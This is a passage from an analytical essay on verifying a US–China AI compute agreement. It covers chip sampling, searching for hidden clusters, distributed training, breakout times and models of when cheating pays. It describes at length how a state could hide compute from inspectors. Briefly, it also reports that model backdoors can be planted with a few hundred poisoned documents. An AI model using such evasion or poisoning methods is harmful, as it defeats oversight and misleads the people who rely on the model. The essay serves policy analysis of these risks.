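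Labels on finished machines can also be faked. CSIS cites a 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers before an inspection. If a chip has a built-in secret key, inspectors should have the chip sign a new message instead of relying on the label.

None of these checks would cover a fab that inspectors did not know about. The nuclear record suggests that intelligence agencies would have to find it. Baker counts four countries in which the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it investigated mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the 1991 Gulf War. Factory records could still provide leads, for instance by showing that a supplier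 had sold silicon wafers or spare parts to a buyer with no declared fab.

### Testing a sample of governed chips

Sampling addresses a different kind of cheating, in which a factory declares its chips but secretly weakens the hardware that enforces the joint keys. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test one device in every thousand by trying to trigger its self-disabling mechanism and comparing detailed images of the chip with the agreed design.

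If inspectors test a share *p* of all output, the chance that they pick at least one of *n* compromised devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. (Aarne and Petrie mislabel this in a footnote as the chance that inspectors sample none.) If they test one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

For a 95% chance of catching a batch of *n* chips, the fraction of output tested, *p*, has to be about 3/*n*. That means testing 0.3% of output to catch a batch of 1,000 and 3% to catch a batch of 100. The tests destroy the chips, so at an output of 1.5 million a year, testing 3% would destroy 45,000 chips a year, compared with 4,500 at 0.3%.

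The formula also assumes that the test always recognises a compromised device. If it recognised them only half the time, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices at the original sampling rate would fall from 63% to 39%. Aarne and Petrie would therefore add other safeguards, such as sending devices to randomly chosen testing sites and paying outside teams to try to get compromised devices past the tests.

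Inspectors can only test devices drawn from declared output. For an undeclared chip, *p* is therefore zero, and testing more devices will not catch it.

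## Searching for hidden clusters

Inspectors cannot sample chips that nobody has declared, so they have to look for the buildings where those chips run. Satellite images would probably reveal an undisguised cluster of 10,000 H100e or more, but a cluster of 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a hotel from outside. If a government tries to hide its cluster, nobody can confidently rule out even a cluster of 100,000 H100e.

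### What a working cluster gives away

A cluster of AI chips needs a large power supply, and a cooling system to match, because the chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Its operator also has to construct or convert a building, buy servers and network switches, and hire people to run them.

At a big site these signs are easy to see. The Chinese company VNET has a data centre with about 123,000 H100e and 221 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Epoch's analysts saw in satellite images that one building had all its chillers and lacked only a roof. Based on how long earlier buildings took, they expected it to be running by the end of 2026. Thermal images can also show whether equipment is working. The satellite company SatVu (2025) released one of a bitcoin-mining site in Texas that was sharp enough to show cooling systems and substations.

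Researchers miss some sites even when nobody is hiding them. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch acknowledges that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Epoch's estimates of a site's cooling capacity can also be too high or too low by a factor of two, so inspectors might find a building and still not know how many chips it held.

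### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what undisguised clusters of different sizes would look like to a searcher. The power figure for the largest cluster comes from Scher and Thiergart.

| Cluster (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment | What it resembles | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | The biggest data centres, crypto mines and factories | Yes |
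| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centres worldwide, plus crypto mines, smelters and paper mills | Usually |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores | Doubtful |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 data centres, plus millions of US businesses | No |

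Cooling equipment can expose a cluster of 10,000 H100e. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need the cooling of a much larger one. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building would look unusual. A cluster of 1,000 H100e is less conspicuous because it can use the same chillers as a supermarket, and one of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container.

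Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but of the same roofs and walls, and a government can close its airspace to them. Network monitoring helps little because the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close by, so they are better for checking a suspected site, especially an underground one, than for finding it.

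The 10,000 H100e line rests largely on one experiment. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that judges from satellite images whether a site is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all those below. There were only four of these, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, including a small university cluster. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that one study cannot establish the smallest size anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

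A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand commercial buildings in the United States would give inspectors 5,900 false alarms to check. The country has 5.9 million such buildings, according to survey data used in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

### What electricity records add

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that electricity records can pick out a small cluster, because many businesses use as much power. Parshall is more hopeful, because few businesses use power as steadily as a cluster. A building's load factor, its average power use divided by its peak, is typically about 0.5 for a business that closes at night and close to 1 for a cluster that trains around the clock. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9.

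By this test, even 16 H100s would stand out if they had their own electricity meter. With cooling, they would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities already find loads this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at what Parshall estimates were 4,000 sites of similar size. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

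However, Parshall assumes that the searchers can trust the meters, and leaves out power generated off the grid. Those assumptions suit a government policing its own companies. Under a key-sharing deal, the suspected cheater might be the government itself, and the Chinese state owns the country's main grid companies. American inspectors would therefore need their own sealed meters at Chinese substations, and China would want the same in the United States.

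### When a government hides the cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers cannot rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated. The best upper limit they can offer is the roughly one million chips that researchers cannot trace to an owner.

Electricity records could not rule out a hidden cluster, because a government could generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, more than enough for 100,000 H100s. They also note that each year's new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's. At that rate, the same computing capacity would need only a tenth of the power after five years. Existing H100s would not become more efficient,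 so this would help only a cheater with newly made chips. Controlling new production therefore also makes the search easier.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is the most detailed study of a hiding place. It examines a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed, housed in 75 to 100 sealed pods that together draw 150–200 MW. Once the cluster was running, its heat would rarely show at the surface in open coastal water. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5–20 km to detect it, which usually means inside the country's territorial sea, and its hum might be mistaken for that of a wind farm.

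Construction and repairs would be much easier to spot. Only about 20–30 ships can lay the power cables such a cluster would need, and monitors can track most of them. Training also needs constant hands-on maintenance. Meta's training of Llama 3 stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours, and technicians cannot easily reach a pod on the seabed. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater clusters much less likely than underground sites or data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings. Researchers have studied those two options much less.

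The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published a plan for a joint US–China regime, is more confident. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The post applies that percentage both to all the world's chips and to China's alone. If the world has about 40 million H100e, the remaining 1.5% is 600,000, enough for six clusters of 100,000. But 1.5% of the 1.78 million in Chinese hands is only about 27,000. Leaving so few unaccounted for would be a remarkable success, given how uncertain the number of smuggled chips is.

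### Whistleblowers, spies and inspectors

The electricians, network engineers and AI researchers at a cluster know what it is, even if it looks ordinary from the air. Scher and Thiergart think governments could use human sources within a year, including spies, leaks, whistleblowers and formal interviews.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rates programmes that pay informants as highly effective against private groups but only weakly effective against states. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of any resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling.

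Whistleblowing would work against a state only if each government promised not to punish citizens who gave military secrets to its main rival, and few people would rely on that promise. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Inspectors could also interview staff, but they would need to choose whom they spoke to and see them without an official present. Even then, engineers might be too afraid to talk.

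AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, code and records of computer use. They might notice if senior researchers disappeared into unexplained jobs, but the main way to find hidden projects would be to compare chip makers' sales records with declared computing. Satellite images and electricity data would only be an extra precaution. Giving them such a minor role seems too relaxed for China, because smuggled chips are missing from the sales records.

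Intelligence agencies can search without permission, and their tips led to most of the known discoveries of undeclared nuclear sites. But to act on a tip under a treaty, a government usually has to share some evidence, which may expose its source. It also needs the right to visit the suspected site.

Challenge inspections let one side name a suspicious site and require the other to admit inspectors at short notice. Rahman rates them as moderately effective against both states and private groups. They would have to cover military bases, since a cheater could otherwise hide its cluster there, and that is a lot for either government to accept. Speed matters most for small sites, because a government might empty a container of 100 H100e overnight but would struggle to clear out 100,000 before inspectors arrived.

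Arms control treaties offer only modest precedents for searching undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. Governments may hesitate because an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and invites retaliation. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year, but only at declared bases.

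Inspectors could also review a building's design during construction to check that it has no hidden rooms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests this for declared data centres, along with studying suppliers' records of specialised equipment other than chips. It warns that a hidden data centre with strong operational security would be hard to find even with a combination of methods.

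### Training spread over many small sites

A cheater might avoid needing a large cluster by splitting training across several smaller sites. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, so they have to be close together. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. The sites average these changes and continue training, and an ordinary internet connection can be enough to link them.

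Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. That treaty would make owners register any cluster above 16 H100e. Rahman built a simulator to see what someone could train in up to two years on sites just below the limit, using 100-megabit connections.

| Training run (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | FLOP one data centre would need for an equally good model |
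|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | about 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first column already allows for the computing lost because the copies drift apart between exchanges. At the largest scale, nearly four-fifths of what is left is also wasted, because the sites have too little memory for a model of the ideal size and the cheater has to train a smaller one for much longer than is efficient. The results for large runs are extrapolations. The biggest real run of this kind that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the size of the run in the last row.

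The two-year limit assumes the slow progress that a strict treaty would aim for. Rahman calculates that, at today's pace of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months would lose out to one that started later with better chips and methods.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an early summary of this research, argues that the two governments would still catch such an operation. They would already have moved most chips into monitored sites, so a cheater would have trouble finding enough. The network would need tens of thousands of small sites, and technicians would have to visit every one. A technician might talk, or a challenge inspection might find evidence linking one site to the rest.

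MIRI also proposes making owners register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Without this rule, a cheater could use older chips that have a lot of memory relative to their speed. Rahman estimates that the rule would force a cheater to run about five times as many sites and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half. MIRI had said in its summary that the cost would nearly double.

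The argument depends heavily on the number of sites, which may be much lower than MIRI suggests. Parshall corrected and modified Rahman's simulator, assumed connections ten times as fast, and found that 298 sites would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need tens of thousands. Parshall expects each site to need only about one repair visit a year, so one or two technicians could maintain 130 sites. Installing the equipment would take more people.

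Parshall then calculated how many random inspections would expose such a network if each site were hidden behind the meter of a business using at least five times as much power. About 235,000 places in the United States could hide 16 H100s in this way. If *k* of *N* possible places contain a hidden site, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is about

*n* = *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)).

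| Training run (FLOP) | Hidden sites | Inspections a year for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 15 | 21,209 |
| 10²⁶ | 298 | 1,172 |
| 10²⁷ | 33,838 | 10 |

MIRI's argument is therefore convincing for very large runs but weak for small ones. By the same formula, catching the two sites that Rahman says could break the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 90,000 visits a year. All these figures assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden site. If they failed to recognise half of the hidden sites they visited, catching a network of 298 sites would take about twice as many visits.

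Parshall considers the workload manageable because US workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. That comparison is fair for the United States policing its own companies, but not for letting Chinese officials make 1,172 random visits a year to American businesses, when New START allowed only 18 inspections a year.

Finding one site might not end the run either, because some recent methods keep working when sites drop out. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) also warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that spreading out a run makes it harder to detect and to shut down.

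Ansari suggests that large training runs might stop being physically detectable within a decade. The individual buildings could well become undetectable. But spreading a run across more buildings requires more chips, so tracking the chips becomes more important as the buildings become harder to find. Tracking would work poorly against a government that already had a large undeclared stock of chips and could place small clusters on its own bases.

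### Chips in storage

Most of these methods fail against chips that are switched off, because those chips use no power and give off no heat. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data centre unit that had its cooling equipment in place but had not started up. The whole unit looked cold in the thermal images. Stored chips would not even need the cooling equipment. A reserve of 100,000 H100s would be 12,500 eight-chip servers, which could sit in an ordinary warehouse with a few guards.

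Only records and people are likely to reveal such a store. Sales documents might show that the chips existed, and a driver or warehouse worker might know where they went. Without a tip, inspectors would have little reason to choose that warehouse over thousands of others.

To use the chips, the cheater would still need a building with enough power and cooling. Preparing it in advance would shorten the breakout time but might show up on satellite images. Inspectors should therefore ask about large buildings with unused power connections or cooling, even if they contain no chips.

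Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the two governments controlled all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the deal began. Every cluster they found would permanently reduce the hidden stock. This is a good reason to concentrate the search at the start, when sales records are fresh and the people who moved the chips are easier to trace. But chips stored in a warehouse during the first search could be running two years later, so some searching would have to continue for as long as the hidden chips still worked.

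## What a cheater could do with the chips left over

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 12 days. It would probably need about a year to match a leading 2026 model, and much longer to overtake a rival with hundreds of times as many chips. A government that left the deal openly could move faster, because it would immediately get back every ungoverned chip it had declared.

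### How the Iran deal measured breakout

The best-known breakout calculation comes from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Turning natural uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges did a little under one unit a year. Before the deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and held several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which had already been through most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. US officials estimated its breakout time at two to three months.

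The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges and keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, too little for a bomb. Each centrifuge does a little under one unit of enrichment work a year, so 5,060 of them need about a year to do 5,000 units. Negotiators chose the limits so that the work would take roughly that long.

Both limits have counterparts in AI. Chips are like centrifuges, and an existing model that a cheater could train further is like low-enriched uranium. A deal that counted only chips would miss the head start a cheater gets from an existing model.

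The one-year figure covered only producing the uranium, and building a bomb would have taken longer. The calculation also assumed that Iran would use its declared centrifuges, so it measured overt breakout. Inspectors monitored Iran's uranium supply and centrifuge workshops to guard against a secret plant. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and by 2022 US officials were measuring its breakout time in weeks.

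### From chips to days

The equivalent calculation for AI is

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *p* × *u*),

where *T* is the training time in seconds, *C* the total FLOP, *N* the number of H100e, *p* the peak speed of each and *u* the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that training achieves. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 50% utilisation, that gives 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second.

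| Training run (FLOP) | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 12 days | 1.2 days | 6 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 116 days | 12 days | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 3.2 years | 116 days | 23 days |
| 10²⁸ | 32 years | 3.2 years | 231 days |

These times are optimistic for the cheater. Meta trained Llama 3 at about 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed, or about 20% of its 8-bit speed. At that rate, every run in the table would take two and a half times as long.

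It is harder to say which row describes today's leading models, because their developers do not publish the training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast of the race to superhuman AI. If the largest training runs have since grown fourfold a year, roughly the earlier trend, they now use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. A run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take 69 days on 500,000 H100e, 347 days on 100,000 and nine and a half years on 10,000.

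A cluster of 10,000 H100e could break a treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months but would have no realistic chance of matching the frontier. A larger cluster would be much easier for Washington to hide than for Beijing. To hide 100,000 H100e, Washington would have to hold back only 0.6% of the 15.7 million that Epoch AI traced to US companies, while Beijing would have to hold back nearly 6% of the 1.78 million in Chinese hands.

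### What the formula leaves out

A cheater needs computing for more than the final training run. Researchers first run many experiments to choose a design and data, and some large runs fail. If the experiments and failed runs used four times as much computing as the final run, a ratio made up for illustration, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would need nearly five years to match a leading 2026 model. The final run alone would take 347 days. The ratio should be lower for a cheater copying a published design than for one trying something new.

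A hidden project would have no customers to serve, so it could use nearly all of its chips for research. By comparison, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that a leading company uses half its computing for research on stronger models, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. But a hidden project would also lack the data that customers generate, which *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes may help to train the next model.

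It would also need experts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people are able to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing, which is a small pool to recruit from in secret. The spending on equipment would also leave evidence.

A cheater could avoid most of this work by stealing a trained model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without training it. The breakout time for that capability would be only the time needed to steal the weights and set up the chips. A deal that limited training but protected weights poorly could fail even if inspectors found every large cluster.

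China might still hesitate to rely on a stolen American model. Andrew Lohn told a US congressional commission on China that the country's incentives are mixed (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). Chinese officials worry that developers can build hidden triggers into a model, and researchers have shown that 250 planted documents can be enough to create one. Lohn also says that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models that try to copy the company's product. A government could test a stolen model before using it for anything important, but could not be sure of finding every trigger.

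Finally, a cheater might use hidden chips to run AI researchers. A model does about two operations per active parameter (a weight it uses at that step) to produce one token, or word fragment. A hypothetical model with 500 billion active parameters would therefore need about 10¹² operations per token. At 10% of peak speed, an H100 would produce 200 tokens a second, enough for four AI researchers working at 50 tokens a second each. A cluster of 100,000 H100e could run about 400,000 of them.

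The real number would probably be much lower, because long tasks use a lot of memory. A project that ran 400,000 AI researchers would also have no chips left for their experiments. The hardest part of the breakout calculation is estimating how fast such a project could improve its own models.

### The hidden project in Plan A

The most detailed public attempt to answer this question is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. It describes a policy called Plan A, under which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They put their chips in audited data centres and make AI research public. In 2035 they pause development at about the level of top human experts, then resume in 2040.

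In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development, about 200 times as many as the covert project has. The group concludes that the project would progress very slowly, because computing power is a main driver of AI progress.

The hidden stock could be larger than that. The group's supplement on covert projects estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With 200 million H100e worldwide, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. A reader who discussed the analysis with the group put the analysis's median at 1.5 million, three times the stock in the scenario's branch. The group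 replied that this figure did not yet account for the chance of detection.

The 1.5% of chips left untracked in Astral Codex Ten's post would be 3 million H100e in 2029. That is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is closer to a bad case than to a central estimate. According to the post, the group calculated that even with that much computing, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

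Gan's model offers a rough check. In it, the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing devoted to it, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast. Better models speed it up further. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. For a hidden project that starts at the same point but has a fixed stock of *N* chips and no outside help, Gan's equations imply a time of about

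31.7 months × √(*R*/*N*),

where *R* is the number of chips the leader uses for research at the start. The constant is more than 18 months because the leader's stock grows during that time and the hidden stock does not.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | If the leader has 100 million research chips | If the leader has 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 37 years | 17 years |
| 1.5 million | 22 years | 10 years |
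| 3 million | 15 years | 7 years |

The first column of times is based on all the world's research chips working as one programme. The second is based on a single company with a fifth of those chips setting the pace, which may be closer to how AI companies work. The group's conclusion seems right for 500,000 H100e under either assumption, but under the second, 3 million would be enough to finish within a decade. Gan assumed the square-root rule rather than measuring it, so the table is better for comparing stocks than for predicting dates.

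Plan A also benefits from starting late, when the declared stock is very large. The world probably has a little over 40 million H100e now. If governments signed a deal today, 500,000 hidden H100e would be about 1.2% of the total, nearly five times the share in the scenario.

### Leaked algorithms

All these times assume that the hidden project gets no outside help, which would be unrealistic under Plan A. The plan makes AI research public, so the project's researchers could read every new result. In Gan's baseline, a country six months behind the leader gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader.

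Public research would let a hidden project catch up much faster than the table suggests, but this help would shrink as the gap closed and stop once the project drew level. The project would then need its own discoveries to move ahead. The AI Futures Project tries to limit this benefit by restricting new algorithms, which a hidden project could copy once they were published, and relying for progress mainly on additional chips, which it could not copy at a scale of 100 million.

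Critics doubt that governments could hold back algorithms for so long. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find, and probably publish, a method that would produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. A hidden project might also rediscover a method that everyone else had agreed not to pursue.

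An algorithm as efficient as the human brain would undermine any argument that 500,000 hidden H100e are too few, though nobody knows how to make one. By a common but very uncertain estimate, the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is also the useful speed of one H100e in the calculations above. With such an algorithm, 500,000 H100e could run half a million human-level minds at human speed.

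Secrecy would not clearly help. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories but kept the research from the public, both governments would learn of a very efficient algorithm at once. Another commenter on the announcement pointed out that each could then run it on hidden chips without the other knowing. The deal would survive only if both governments were too afraid of the result to try.

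The group treats the analysis as unfinished. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. In the scenario, the two governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors and ways to monitor AI without exposing private data. The group thinks that without such tools the governments would still very likely find a project with 500,000 H100e, but it is less sure.

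### Leaving the deal openly

Overt breakout starts with a much larger stock than a hidden cluster. Here is how long a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the rough size of a leading 2026 run, would take on different stocks:

| Stock | H100e | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden cluster | 100,000 | 347 days |
| Smuggled chips in China (Epoch AI's median) | 660,000 | 53 days |
| China's official stock | 1.12 million | 31 days |
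| Chips traced to US companies | 15.7 million | 2.2 days |

The last three times are lower limits, because no government could use its whole stock as a single cluster. The chips are spread over many buildings, and engineers would struggle to combine Huawei's with Nvidia's. But even half of China's official stock would be enough to finish in only about two months.

If Beijing broke out openly with its declared chips, Washington would have at least 31 days' warning before the run finished. A secret run on 100,000 H100e would take 347 days, so it would leave less warning only if it stayed hidden for more than about 316 days. That could happen, because disguised clusters are hard to rule out. But if inspectors usually found such a cluster within six months, the declared chips would be the more urgent problem.

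China may be an exception, because its undeclared stock could be about as large as its declared one. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 700,000 H100s per gigawatt, that is roughly a million H100e, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 through 2025. The conversion is crude, and the total would be higher if some of the chips are newer than the H100. Beijing would first have to collect these chips from many owners, so the immediate danger is smaller than the total suggests.

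China would also lose some computing power if it left the deal openly, because Washington could cut off the American-owned part of what Chinese companies use abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that they use roughly one million H100e abroad in total.

The American lead would grow if the present restrictions worked. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, chips made in 2026 would give the United States 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as they would give China. Washington could also pool chips that now belong to competing companies. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that a national project could bring training runs to a given size two years sooner. For Beijing, an American walkout is therefore the more serious breakout threat, even if Washington hides nothing.

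Plan A would make an open break more dangerous over time. It keeps adding chips so that any hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the total, but if the deal collapsed, whoever held those added chips could use them. Larsen cites Tom Davidson's criticism that this creates "dry tinder", a large amount of computing power that governments could quickly redirect to the research they had been holding back.

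In Gan's model, the leader has paused and a follower six months behind starts advancing in secret. But the follower runs its whole national programme at full speed, so the results fit an open break better than a small hidden cluster. If it started when the pause began, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it started after two years of growth in computing, it would need only 5.74 months to close the same capability gap. A follower with as much computing as the leader would need 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

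Joint keys could disadvantage the side that had complied more fully in this race, since its governed chips would stay locked. Suppose the United States had replaced 95% of its 15.7 million H100e with governed chips, while China had replaced none of its official stock. If China then left the deal, it would have 1.12 million unrestricted H100e and the United States would have only 785,000.

A careful cheater might combine the two kinds of breakout. It could use a small hidden cluster for experiments, settle on a design, and expel the inspectors only when it was ready for the final training run. The hidden cluster itself would never have to exceed the training limit, and the other side would have only as much warning as it took to restart the declared chips and finish one run.

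## Whether each side gains by cheating

A government that could break out would still have to decide whether doing so was worth the risk. With Aarne and Petrie's example figures, cheating is worthwhile only if it gives the cheater about a 74% chance of winning the race that follows. That threshold drops quickly if the government values winning more. Joint keys could also make the threshold easier to reach, because they slow the honest side's response.

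### The cheater's gamble

Aarne and Petrie model two rival states that have signed a deal and must each decide whether to keep it. If both keep it, the present balance of power lasts and they avoid the major risks from AI. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and abandons the deal too, and they race until one wins or a catastrophe ruins them both.

The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of a deal that both sides keep. It equals 1 and serves as the unit for the other values.
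- U(W) is the value of winning the race, meaning a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe. A government with a U(W) of 2 values victory twice as highly as the deal.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or AI that nobody can control.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first side to cheat wins, provided there is no catastrophe. It is 0.5 if cheating brings no head start.

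Losing the race counts as zero, the same as a catastrophe. The deal therefore holds as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.9 gives 1.35, so cheating pays only if P(W|D) is above 1/1.35, or 0.74. If U(W) is 2, the threshold is 1/1.8, or 0.56, which is little better than a coin toss. The table gives the chance of winning above which cheating pays:

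| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.89 | Never pays |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.67 | Never pays |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Where the threshold is below 0.5, a government would prefer an even race to the deal, and no amount of inspection would change its mind. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, this happens once winning is worth more than about 2.2 times the deal. In the other direction, racing never pays if P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when U(W) is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print this condition as 1/U(W), which is a slip.)

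Aarne and Petrie base their 10% on a 2023 survey in which the median of 2,778 machine learning researchers saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They think the risk would be higher in a race without cooperation, especially if the estimate includes wars and other lesser disasters. Their 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. A state that valued every extra piece of territory and wealth equally would put U(W) between 2 and 10, while a state that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1.

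Each side's decision depends on the figures its leaders believe, and the two governments may believe different ones. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Leaders who think this way may be less tempted to cheat because they see no decisive victory to win, but they may also find the deal less attractive because they see less danger in a race.

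The assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe also favours the deal. An essay in Lawfare gives it some support, arguing that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out with a rival whose AI gave it unassailable military power. But Aarne and Petrie accept that most states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth half as much as the deal, the threshold in their example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

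### How hidden chips change the odds

Hidden chips raise P(W|D) by letting the cheater work while its rival complies, and slow detection gives the cheater more time. A small extension of the model illustrates how the two effects combine, using assumed inputs.

Suppose two equal countries have paused, and one secretly uses a share *s* of its chips for *D* months before the other detects this and responds. As in Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of computing, so the cheater gains a lead of *D*√*s* months of full-speed work. Suppose also that a 12-month lead is decisive, which is one of the cases Gan considers, and that the odds rise in a straight line up to that point. Then

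P(W|D) = 0.5 + *D*√*s*/24,

up to a maximum of 1. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating starts to pay if the chips stay hidden for this long:

| Share of the cheater's chips that are hidden | If winning is worth 1.5 | If winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 months | 13 months |
| 10% | 18 months | 4 months |
| 37% | 9.5 months | 2 months |

The last row is roughly China's position if Beijing declared none of its smuggled chips and Epoch AI's median estimate were right. Inspectors would have less than ten months to find the chips, even with the lower value of winning. If they found half of them at the start, they would have about 40% more time. The table probably makes cheating look too easy, because it assumes that a hidden project has the staff, data and models of an open one.

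### Suspicion

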